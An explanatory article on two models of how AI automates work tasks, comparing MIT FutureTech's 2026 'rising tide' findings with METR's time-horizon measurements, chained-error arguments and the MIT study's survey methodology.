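# Crashing Waves and Rising Tides: Two Models of How AI Automates Work Tasks

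## What the two models of automation say

"Crashing waves" and "rising tides" describe two ways artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the tasks in people's jobs. In a crashing wave, AI quickly masters a narrow set of tasks while its ability at other tasks hardly changes. In a rising tide, AI improves at a wide range of tasks at a similar pace. The terms come from MIT FutureTech, a research group that used them in April 2026 to frame a large study of language models (LLMs), AI systems that train on text and answer in text. Its researchers wanted to know whether, as these systems improve, workers will see one set of tasks suddenly become automatable or all tasks gradually become more so.

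A wave would be harder on workers than a tide, because they could watch AI fail at their work for years, conclude that the work was safe, and then find out within a short time that it was not. The first version of the study warned of "harsh surprises for human workers", a phrase that Krass quoted for a business audience in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce*.

### Two ends of a continuum

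*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) treats the two patterns as the ends of a continuum. At one end, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. At the other, success rates rise gradually and by similar amounts across many tasks. The success rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that meet a stated standard, which in this study is usually that a manager would accept the output without edits. The researchers ask which end progress is closer to, and the answer may differ between kinds of work.

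Matthias Mertens, lead author of *Crashing Waves and Rising Tides*, explained the difference to Murray in *How will AI automation hit* by describing people standing on a beach. A crashing wave suddenly knocks a few of them over, while a rising tide gradually brings the water up around everyone. Moravec (1998) had used a similar image in robotics. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* pictured computers as water slowly flooding a "landscape of human competence", from lowlands such as arithmetic, through the foothills of chess and theorem proving, to peaks such as social interaction.

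To make the metaphor measurable, the MIT researchers plot AI's success rate against task duration, the time a human worker needs for the task, which is a rough measure of difficulty. Duration runs along the horizontal axis on a scale where each step multiplies the time by ten, so six minutes, one hour and ten hours are equally spaced. The success rate runs up the vertical axis. The resulting line, called the success–duration curve, normally falls from left to right because AI does worse on longer tasks.

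Mertens and colleagues illustrate the two patterns with a pair of such plots. In the crashing-wave panel, the curve is steep. Success is close to certain on short tasks and close to zero on long ones, and nearly all of the fall happens over a small range of durations in between. In the rising-tide panel, the curve is so shallow that it looks almost like a straight line, and success rates do not differ much between short and long tasks. A better language model shifts either curve, but success rates change much only for tasks near the drop if the curve is steep, and for all tasks if it is shallow.

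### Log-odds, slope and the logistic curve

A success rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so a straight line describes it poorly over a long range. Statisticians avoid this problem by using log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 50% means odds of 1 and 80% means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a success rate of 50%, 1 to about 73%, 2 to about 88% and 3 to about 95%. Negative values mirror these, so −3 corresponds to about 5%.

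The logistic function converts log-odds back into a success rate. For log-odds *z*, the success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which traces an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. Mertens and colleagues assume that the log-odds, unlike the success rate itself, change in a straight line:

log-odds of success = *α* + *δR* + *β* log₁₀(*T*)

Here *T* is the task duration and *R* is the release date of the language model. The number *α* sets the starting level, and *δ* is the rise in log-odds per unit of calendar time. The slope, *β*, is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times longer. The curve is flat when *β* is near zero and steep when it is strongly negative.

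Suppose two curves both give a 50% success rate on a one-hour task. One has a slope of −0.27, close to what the MIT team measured, and the other has a slope of −3, made up for illustration. A new language model then raises the log-odds of success by 1 at every task duration.

| Task duration | Flat curve (slope −0.27) | Gain, in points | Steep curve (slope −3) | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
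| 6 minutes | 57% → 78% | 21 | 95% → 98% | 3 |
| 1 hour | 50% → 73% | 23 | 50% → 73% | 23 |
| 10 hours | 43% → 67% | 24 | 5% → 12% | 7 |

Both curves got the same push, so the gains differ only because the tasks started at different places on the S-shape. For a small push, the gain in the success rate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting rate. That product is 0.25 at 50% and less than 0.05 at 5% or 95%. All three tasks start near the middle of the flat curve, where a push has the most effect, but only the one-hour task starts near the middle of the steep curve.

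After two more pushes of the same size, the steep curve has the one-hour task at 95%, the ten-hour task at 50%, and the hundred-hour task still at 5%. The large gains have moved from shorter tasks to longer ones, which is why "wave" is a fair name for the steep case. On the flat curve, the same three pushes leave every task from six minutes to a hundred hours between 92% and 96%.

The two curves also differ in how much longer a task must be before success collapses. On the steep curve, the success rate before any push falls from 90% at about 11 minutes to 10% at about 5.4 hours. On the flat curve, the same fall would require about sixteen successive tenfold increases in duration, so the curve stays in its middle section across the whole range of real job lengths.

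### Why one curve might be steeper than another

Mertens and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce a curve of this form. They assume that a task contains critical steps and that a fatal error in any of them spoils the result. The number of critical steps grows with task duration *T* as *N* = *N*₀*T*^*γ*, where *N*₀ is the number in a task of unit length and *γ* governs how quickly interdependent steps accumulate as tasks get longer. A language model completes *B* steps before its first fatal error and succeeds if *B* is at least *N*. If the logarithm of *B* varies across attempts according to a logistic distribution with spread *σ*, the success rate is a logistic function of log duration with slope −*γ*/*σ*.

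On this account, the slope reflects how the work is structured. The curve is steep, with a large *γ*, when a long task is one long chain in which a mistake at step twelve makes step forty worthless. It is flat when a long task mostly contains more loosely connected material, because the extra length adds few critical steps. A better language model has a higher typical *B*, which shifts the whole curve without changing its slope.

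The researchers attribute differences in slope between kinds of work to differences in *γ*, which measures how tightly a task's steps are linked. But the slope is a ratio that also depends on *σ*, which measures how much the number of steps completed before a fatal error varies. A larger *σ* would flatten the curve too, and the slope alone cannot separate the two explanations. A flat curve is therefore good evidence that short and long tasks have similar success rates, but much weaker evidence about why.

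### Two meanings of "abrupt"

"Abrupt" can mean two things in this debate, and they are easy to confuse. It can describe how gains are spread across tasks, with AI improving a great deal at a few and not at all at the rest. It can also describe how quickly AI goes from failing at a single task to succeeding at it, if that takes months instead of decades.

The slope measures only how gains are spread across tasks. Their speed depends on *δ*, the rise in log-odds per year, which a single success–duration curve doesn't show. Taking any one task from a 5% success rate to 95% requires a rise of about 6 in log-odds, whether the curve is flat or steep. If log-odds rose by 6 in one year on a flat curve, AI would go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at nearly every task in the economy within about that year. The gains would be as broad as a rising tide, but they would not be gradual.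 If log-odds rose by only 0.5 a year on a steep curve, the gains at any given moment would be limited to a narrow range of tasks, yet each task would take twelve years to go from 5% to 95%.

For a given growth rate in the task duration at which AI succeeds half the time, a steeper curve does mean faster change on each task. If that duration grows tenfold every year, the log-odds of success on any fixed task rise by 3 a year on the steep curve and by 0.27 a year on the flat one. Going from 5% to 95% success then takes about two years on the steep curve and about 22 on the flat one. A steep slope therefore looks alarming next to the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and tracks this duration.

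Descriptions of the crashing wave refer to both breadth and speed. Mertens and colleagues cover both in their summary, where they write of capabilities that jump "across narrow task sets". *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), the announcement from their group, MIT FutureTech, is mainly about speed. It describes "out-of-nowhere capability gains" and AI that goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a few years. A full crashing wave is both narrow and sudden. Progress that is broad and very fast fits neither name well, and the researchers caution that a flat curve does not imply slow improvement. A flat curve is strong evidence against narrow, concentrated gains, but only the dates of the language models can settle whether the change is also slow enough to be comfortable.

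### Publication and reception

MIT FutureTech released the first version of the study as a preprint, before peer review, on 1 April 2026. It used 17,205 evaluations, in which people with experience of an occupation graded LLM outputs on more than 3,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's occupational database. Mertens and colleagues released a revision on 21 July 2026 with 60,845 evaluations of 6,648 tasks, which are 58% of the tasks the team plans to survey. The revision changed many of the numbers but still concluded that progress resembles a rising tide. The April news stories and Krass's account use the earlier figures, while Murray reports the revised ones.

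The year before the preprint came out, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG, four in ten workers named job loss to AI among their main fears, nearly double the share of a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI angst mutates into 'FOBO' as Fear of Becoming Obsolete takes over*, compared the MIT findings with the prediction and the survey, and concluded that the fear was reasonable but early. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) described a "slower shift" that would give worried workers more time to adapt.

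Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* went further and presented the research as showing that AI will not replace workers en masse. The study cannot support that conclusion because it graded AI outputs on separate tasks, with all the necessary information supplied by the researchers, and did not observe employers deciding which workers to keep. Neil Thompson, who directs the group, said at an MIT conference that Krass reported on that losing tasks is different from losing a job, and that an employer has to solve many practical problems before a capable AI system does useful work. Mertens told Murray that the success rates do not show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today.

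The journalists did have some encouragement from MIT FutureTech, which opened its announcement with a forecast by Amodei that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything shortly after 2027, and then called crashing waves "the exception, not the rule". Several reports also repeated the hopeful claim that workers will see the change coming, without the researchers' warning that gradual change does not protect anyone by itself. Lichtenberg quoted that warning, but he also described crashing waves as METR's model of progress. The evidence behind it is largely METR's, but the MIT group gave METR's findings that name.

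## The case for crashing waves

Several groups of researchers have found support for the crashing-wave view, though they describe their findings in other terms. Some wrote about how errors accumulate over a long task. METR measured how long a task AI can complete. Others, working with much older language models, reported abilities that large models had and small ones lacked. This work all suggests that a modest improvement in AI can suddenly bring a new group of tasks within reach.

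### How small errors add up

The chained-error argument, like the MIT group's explanation of the slope, applies to tasks where one mistake can ruin the result. A proof fails if one line does not follow, and a program can fail if one function returns the wrong value. If such a task has *n* steps and an AI system gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *q*ⁿ.

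An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and raising its per-step success rate to 99.9% increases that to about 90%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% | almost 0 |

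Anyone who tested only single steps would hardly notice this improvement. But it makes errors ten times rarer, so the system can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. The length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. The success rate changes little on ten-step tasks, which the system could already do, or on 10,000-step tasks, where an error still ruins nearly every attempt. Workers whose tasks have 1,000 steps would see AI go from succeeding about once in 23,000 attempts to more than once in three.

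Mertens and colleagues trace the view that performance decays exponentially with the number of dependent steps to two sources from 2023. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues tested language models of the time on problems such as multiplying longer and longer numbers, and found that accuracy collapsed as the problems grew. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a public debate that because a language model writes one word fragment at a time, if each fragment may make the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length.

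LeCun saw this as a reason to give up on that kind of model. The models he was discussing are now long out of date, and his conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. Long tasks are very hard at a fixed error rate, but every cut in the error rate makes much longer tasks feasible.

### How METR measured time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) supplied the main evidence that success falls steeply with task length. The researchers gave people and AI agents (language models with tools that let them act over many steps) 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 take between one minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning research projects of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input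 files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience and timed more than 800 attempts. The researchers defined a task's duration as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. They excluded failed attempts, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more succeeded. They estimated the durations of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

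Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times. Software scored the attempts, and the researchers converted each score to a pass or a fail. On tasks with graded scores, such as a program's speed, the agent passed if it reached a threshold representing human performance.

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve of the kind that the MIT group later used:

log-odds of success = *β*(log *h* − log *t*)

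where *t* is the task's duration for humans. The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, the duration at which the agent succeeds half the time. The number *β* is the steepness of the curve, which METR writes as a positive number.

In the March 2025 version of the study, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A later revision added OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Over those six years, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, doubled every 204 days but was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

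The gap between the two horizons shows how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If tasks have to be four to six times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, the log-odds of success fall by 1.8 to 2.3 for each tenfold increase in task length. The MIT group measured a fall of 0.27 on more open-ended and much more varied tasks. By METR's measurements, AI progress on software and research tasks looks far more like a wave.

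According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the results, AI agents often seem to struggle more to string together long sequences of actions than to find the skill or knowledge for a single step. This explanation is close to the chained-error argument.

### A half-life for AI agents

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) turned that explanation into a simple model of METR's data. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

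Ord found that the model fits about as well overall as METR's curve, with one adjustable number for each agent instead of two. It also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when a job requires more reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data.

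But METR's fitted curves are all less steep than Ord's. Where it crosses 50%, Ord's curve falls by about 3.2 in log-odds per tenfold increase in duration, while METR's fall by only 1.8 to 2.3. One possible reason is that some tasks are easier per minute than others. As Ord pointed out, if each task has its own constant failure rate, the average success rate across tasks declines more slowly than any single exponential curve.

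METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, shows that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how reliably a model completes them. At the time of that analysis, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed at random, with the same probability per minute on every task, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

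This counts against the idea that duration alone decides what AI can do, but it may strengthen the case for sudden change. A curve that averages over many tasks can decline smoothly even if, on most of those tasks, AI either always fails or always succeeds. Workers who depend on one of those tasks could see a sharper change than the average curve suggests, although results from a single model cannot show how quickly any task went from failure to success.

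### Can AI repair its own mistakes?

The most common objection to the chained-error argument is that an AI agent can correct its mistakes. It can run its program, see an error message and try again. The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail and that the steps are independent, and neither assumption holds when the agent can retry.

Repair does not necessarily flatten the curve. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected mistake. This is the same as raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% in the table above, and it mainly moves the wave towards longer tasks. To flatten the curve, repair would have to work better on long tasks than on short ones, for instance because a long project offers more chances to test earlier work.

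METR's transcripts fit the idea that the wave reaches longer tasks as models get better at fixing their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in 2. The researchers list better adaptation to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons grew. o1 gave up too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures came from harder tasks.

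People may be better than AI at correcting their earlier failures, which would make their success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, human attempts succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, that should fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but Ord noticed that it stayed above 20%. Alternatively, the data may mix people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected anything.

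Errors can also make further errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which models were given the knowledge and the plan they needed and only had to carry out the steps. In models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, earlier mistakes raised the error rate on later steps, so success would fall even faster than the formula predicts. The model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first. Asking a model to reconsider does not reliably fix errors, because the model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

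### Time horizons in 2026

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the figures in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
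| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, and the fix lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the earlier figures do not.

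With the expanded collection, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the horizon doubled faster in recent data, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In January, Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

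By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week,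 and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both articles say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 study found seven, so the pace has roughly doubled.

These figures allow an estimate of how sudden the wave would be for a single type of task. With a slope between −1.8 and −2.3, the average success rate on tasks of a given duration rises from 5% to 95% as the horizon doubles about 8 to 11 times. That takes five to six and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or two and a half to three and a half years if it doubles every 3.6 months. Even spread over years, the change might well feel abrupt to a worker.

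### How solid are the curves?

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

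The crashing-wave argument also depends on the steepness of the curve, which has received less attention. The curve looks flatter for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models. The model's 80% horizon of a little over an hour and 50% horizon of 12 hours imply a slope of about −1.4. Taken at face value, this flattening would mean METR's own results are moving towards a rising tide.

However, a March 2026 METR analysis gives reasons to think the true curve is steeper. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures make the fitted logistic curve shallower. When the analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which brings the slope back to about −2. Errors in the human completion times also tend to make the curve look too shallow. A version of the statistical model with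 the same slope for all AI systems best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, as one would expect if progress moves the curve sideways without changing its shape.

The curve may not be equally steep everywhere, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within that flat stretch, METR's tasks fit the rising-tide pattern, since an AI that can do the shorter ones can nearly do the longer ones.

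### What a time horizon does not show

A time horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do everything a person does in a working day. One of the 2025 study's main authors wrote a note for METR nine months later because many readers had drawn conclusions the author thought the evidence did not fully support. The horizon measures how much human work a task replaces, not how long an AI system can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at much faster than people do.

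The horizon also doesn't show which tasks an employer can safely automate. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR cannot measure horizons at rates that high. By one estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each level of duration, which is more than METR had in its whole collection at the time of the 2026 expansion.

METR's human times are for people new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues compared workers on a small set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times and was worse than predictions based on the maintainers' times. A task that METR lists as eight hours may therefore take an experienced employee one hour.

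In July 2025, METR compared horizons across fields. They were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Horizons in the other fields also grew exponentially. If every field followed the latest 3.6-month doubling time, a field 40 to 100 times behind would reach today's software horizon in about a year and a half to two years. On the crashing-wave view, separate waves would then reach different occupations at different times. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

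Some tasks do not show the steep decline. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, and a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the reason is unclear, according to the METR note. This exception is important because METR's evidence for a steep curve is strongest in software.

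METR favours tasks whose steps depend on each other. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, than solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems. METR does not count the latter as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. The chained-error argument should apply well to tasks with dependent steps, but many long tasks in ordinary jobs are closer to a set of short, separate ones.

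The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 features that make work "messy", such as limited resources or a changing environment. They found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

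### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

An older argument for abrupt progress is that language models can gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) argued that developers could forecast how a model's overall performance would improve with size, but not when it would acquire a particular skill. If that is right, nobody can tell from today's models which tasks the next one will suddenly be able to do.

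Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method can create the jump. For example, a test might require a model to produce a ten-digit number and give credit only if every digit is correct. A model that is 50% accurate on each digit gets the whole number right about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per digit it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. The test score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even when accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

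The arithmetic is the same as in the chained-error argument, with digits in place of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to show that the underlying ability improves smoothly. Defenders of the crashing-wave model can accept that, because their claim is about when the finished work becomes usable. Whether the jump matters in practice depends on how useful a partly correct result is. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is a failure, so all-or-nothing scoring suits it. A market report with one weak paragraph still saves its author most of the work, so all-or-nothing scoring makes progress on such tasks look more sudden than it is.

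## How the MIT study tested the two models

Much ordinary work can't be graded against an answer key, and partly flawed work can still be useful, so MIT FutureTech asked people with experience in a job whether a manager would accept AI's work without changes. Mertens and colleagues began collecting these judgments on 22 September 2025 and were still collecting them when they released the revised study in July 2026.

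Funding for the study came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and a technology company that the researchers do not name, so readers cannot tell whether the company makes any of the AI models in the study. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), also recommended a grant to MIT of $13.3 million over four years for Neil Thompson's research on trends in AI and computing.

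### From 18,786 tasks to 6,648

The O*NET database divides American jobs into 18,786 tasks, each with a short description such as "Train people in computer system use." Many of the tasks are physical, so the researchers first had OpenAI's GPT-4 estimate how much time a language model could save a worker on each one. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) for which the estimate was at least 10%.

The 10% threshold is low compared with the 50% saving that Eloundou and colleagues required when they sorted O*NET tasks in a similar way in 2024. The instructions for GPT-4 list surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples of work below the 10% threshold. They place scientific experiments above it because a language model can help document the protocol. A task can therefore qualify because a model helps with the paperwork, even if most of the work happens at a laboratory bench.

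GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, then wrote six concrete examples, or "task instances", of each task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough usable instances, leaving 11,536 in the survey pool. They plan to collect grades on two instances of each task and keep the other four as spares.

| Stage | O*NET tasks | Task instances |
|---|---|---|
| Full O*NET database | 18,786 | none yet |
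| After GPT-4's screening | 11,768 | none yet |
| Survey pool | 11,536 | 69,216 |
| Planned for grading | 11,536 | 23,072 |
| Graded by July 2026 | 6,648 | 12,078 |

The survey pool is much larger than the set of tasks that workers have graded, and news coverage of the April version blurred the difference. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had used 41 models on more than 11,000 tasks and that experienced workers had scored the outputs. Axios reported 11,500 tasks and more than 17,000 graded outputs, but not how many tasks those outputs covered. Workers grade five outputs per instance, so the graded outputs covered only about 3,400 instances, from a little over 3,000 tasks. Even the July results cover only 35% of the O*NET database.

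The graded tasks are not a random sample of the pool either. Mertens and colleagues think they probably include too many occupations whose workers are easy to recruit for a survey. If occupations that are hard to survey are also hard to automate, the success rates are too high. In the April version, white-collar work was over-represented, and the sampled occupations had a median wage of $29 an hour, compared with $33 across the more than 900 occupations the team wants to cover. By then, workers had graded 1,955 outputs for computer and mathematical tasks but only 40 for farming, fishing and forestry.

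### How GPT-5 wrote the task instances

The researchers told GPT-5 to take the role of someone in the occupation and describe a realistic work situation in no more than 150 words. The situation had to be difficult enough for an experienced worker but require no more education than the job usually does. They also told GPT-5 to avoid exam-style questions, and to use plain language for manual and vocational jobs.

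GPT-5 then checked that each instance it had written contained all the information a model needed and could be completed by producing text alone, such as drafting an email but not sending it. If an instance failed a check, GPT-5 wrote a new one, with up to ten rounds for each task.

The last check was whether the instance represented a meaningful part of the O*NET task. In one example from the instructions, a home health aide helps clients bathe, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping clients eat would cover at most a tenth of that task, because the work is physical care. By contrast, drafting a user manual covers nearly all of a technical writer's task of producing documentation.

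Some of the instances that passed still have the model plan an activity instead of doing it. One O*NET task is to help students who need extra support outside class. In the instance based on it, a student with dyslexia has to revise a literary essay by the next day, and the model must outline how it would run a 30-minute video call. A good outline shows that the model knows how to tutor, but someone still has to run the call.

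GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. A model that writes its own test may produce situations it handles well, even if not told to. The workers who graded the answers could reject an instance as unrealistic or unrepresentative, which gave some protection but would not catch a set of realistic tasks that were slightly too easy for AI.

### The 41 models

The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. Twenty-one are proprietary, so their developers control access to them, and 20 are open-weight, so anyone can download them. They range from Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small model with about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-5. The researchers tested GPT-5 with and without its extended reasoning mode and counted these as two models.

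Many of these models, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were already weak or out of date when the survey began. The researchers included them to separate the effect of model size from the effect of newer releases. Twenty of the 41 models have more than 100 billion parameters, by the researchers' estimates, and 25 came out in 2025.

An average over all 41 models therefore understates what the best AI could do at the time. To measure progress, the researchers also separately analysed frontier models, which were among the best available in a given quarter. These account for 31,596 of the 60,845 grades.

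The researchers ran every model on its default settings and gave each the same prompt. The prompt named an occupation and a task, presented the instance, and asked for a clear, well-structured answer of no more than 700 words. Using one prompt ensured that differences in the grades came from the models and not from skill in prompting. A worker who adapted the prompt to each model, or asked for corrections, might have got better results.

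The models also had to work from the prompt alone. They could not open a spreadsheet, run a program or ask a colleague what the client meant, whereas METR's agents could run their code and respond to errors. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out work that depends on files, software or repeated conversations with people.

The researchers set the 700-word limit so that graders wouldn't have to read very long answers. The limit is tight for some tasks, because the researchers instructed GPT-5 to write situations that someone could answer well in up to three pages, and 700 words usually fill about a page and a half.

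### Who graded the answers

Mertens and colleagues recruited the graders on Prolific, an online platform where people take part in paid research. Graders had to live in the United States, have a Prolific approval rating of at least 75%, and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. In the April version, the experience requirement excluded 21% of the people who tried to take the survey.

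The researchers could directly verify work histories for only some participants in some occupations. Those participants' answers were similar to the answers of people who had passed only the survey's indirect checks. This is reassuring, but some of the others may still have exaggerated their experience.

Each participant chose a task from a list for their occupation and read one instance of it. They then had to confirm that they understood the instance, that it was realistic, and that it represented the O*NET task. If they could not, they received another. If even one participant called an instance unrealistic or unrepresentative, the study removed it for everyone.

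Each participant then graded answers from five of the 41 models, without being told that AI had written them. Some participants may have guessed, since they saw five answers to the same request, all with neat headings and lists. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had enough information to judge the answers, and discarded the grades of anyone who did not agree that they did.

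Having one person grade all five answers makes comparisons between models fairer, because a strict grader is strict with every model. But nearly every instance had only one grader, so the data provide little evidence of how often two experienced workers would disagree over the same answer. Random disagreement could make the success–duration curve look flatter than it is.

### How much data the researchers threw out

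The researchers excluded 43% of the data they collected and gathered new data to replace it. In April the excluded share was 34.6%. They removed participants who gave nearly the same grade to everything, contradicted themselves, gave implausible task durations, or spent very little time on the survey pages.

The survey also contained four attention checks to test whether people were reading carefully. The study excluded anyone who failed more than one, which removed 9.8% of participants in the April version. People who failed exactly one could stay, and they supplied 24,680 of the final grades, or about 41%.

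That is a large share, so it matters whether these participants graded differently. The slope of the success–duration curve is −0.27 both for them and for participants who passed every check. However, they saw less difference between old and new models. With each later year of model release, the log-odds of a passing grade rose by 0.34 among participants who had failed one check, compared with 0.41 among those who had passed them all. Careless grading may therefore hide some of the progress in AI, but it does not seem to explain the flat curve.

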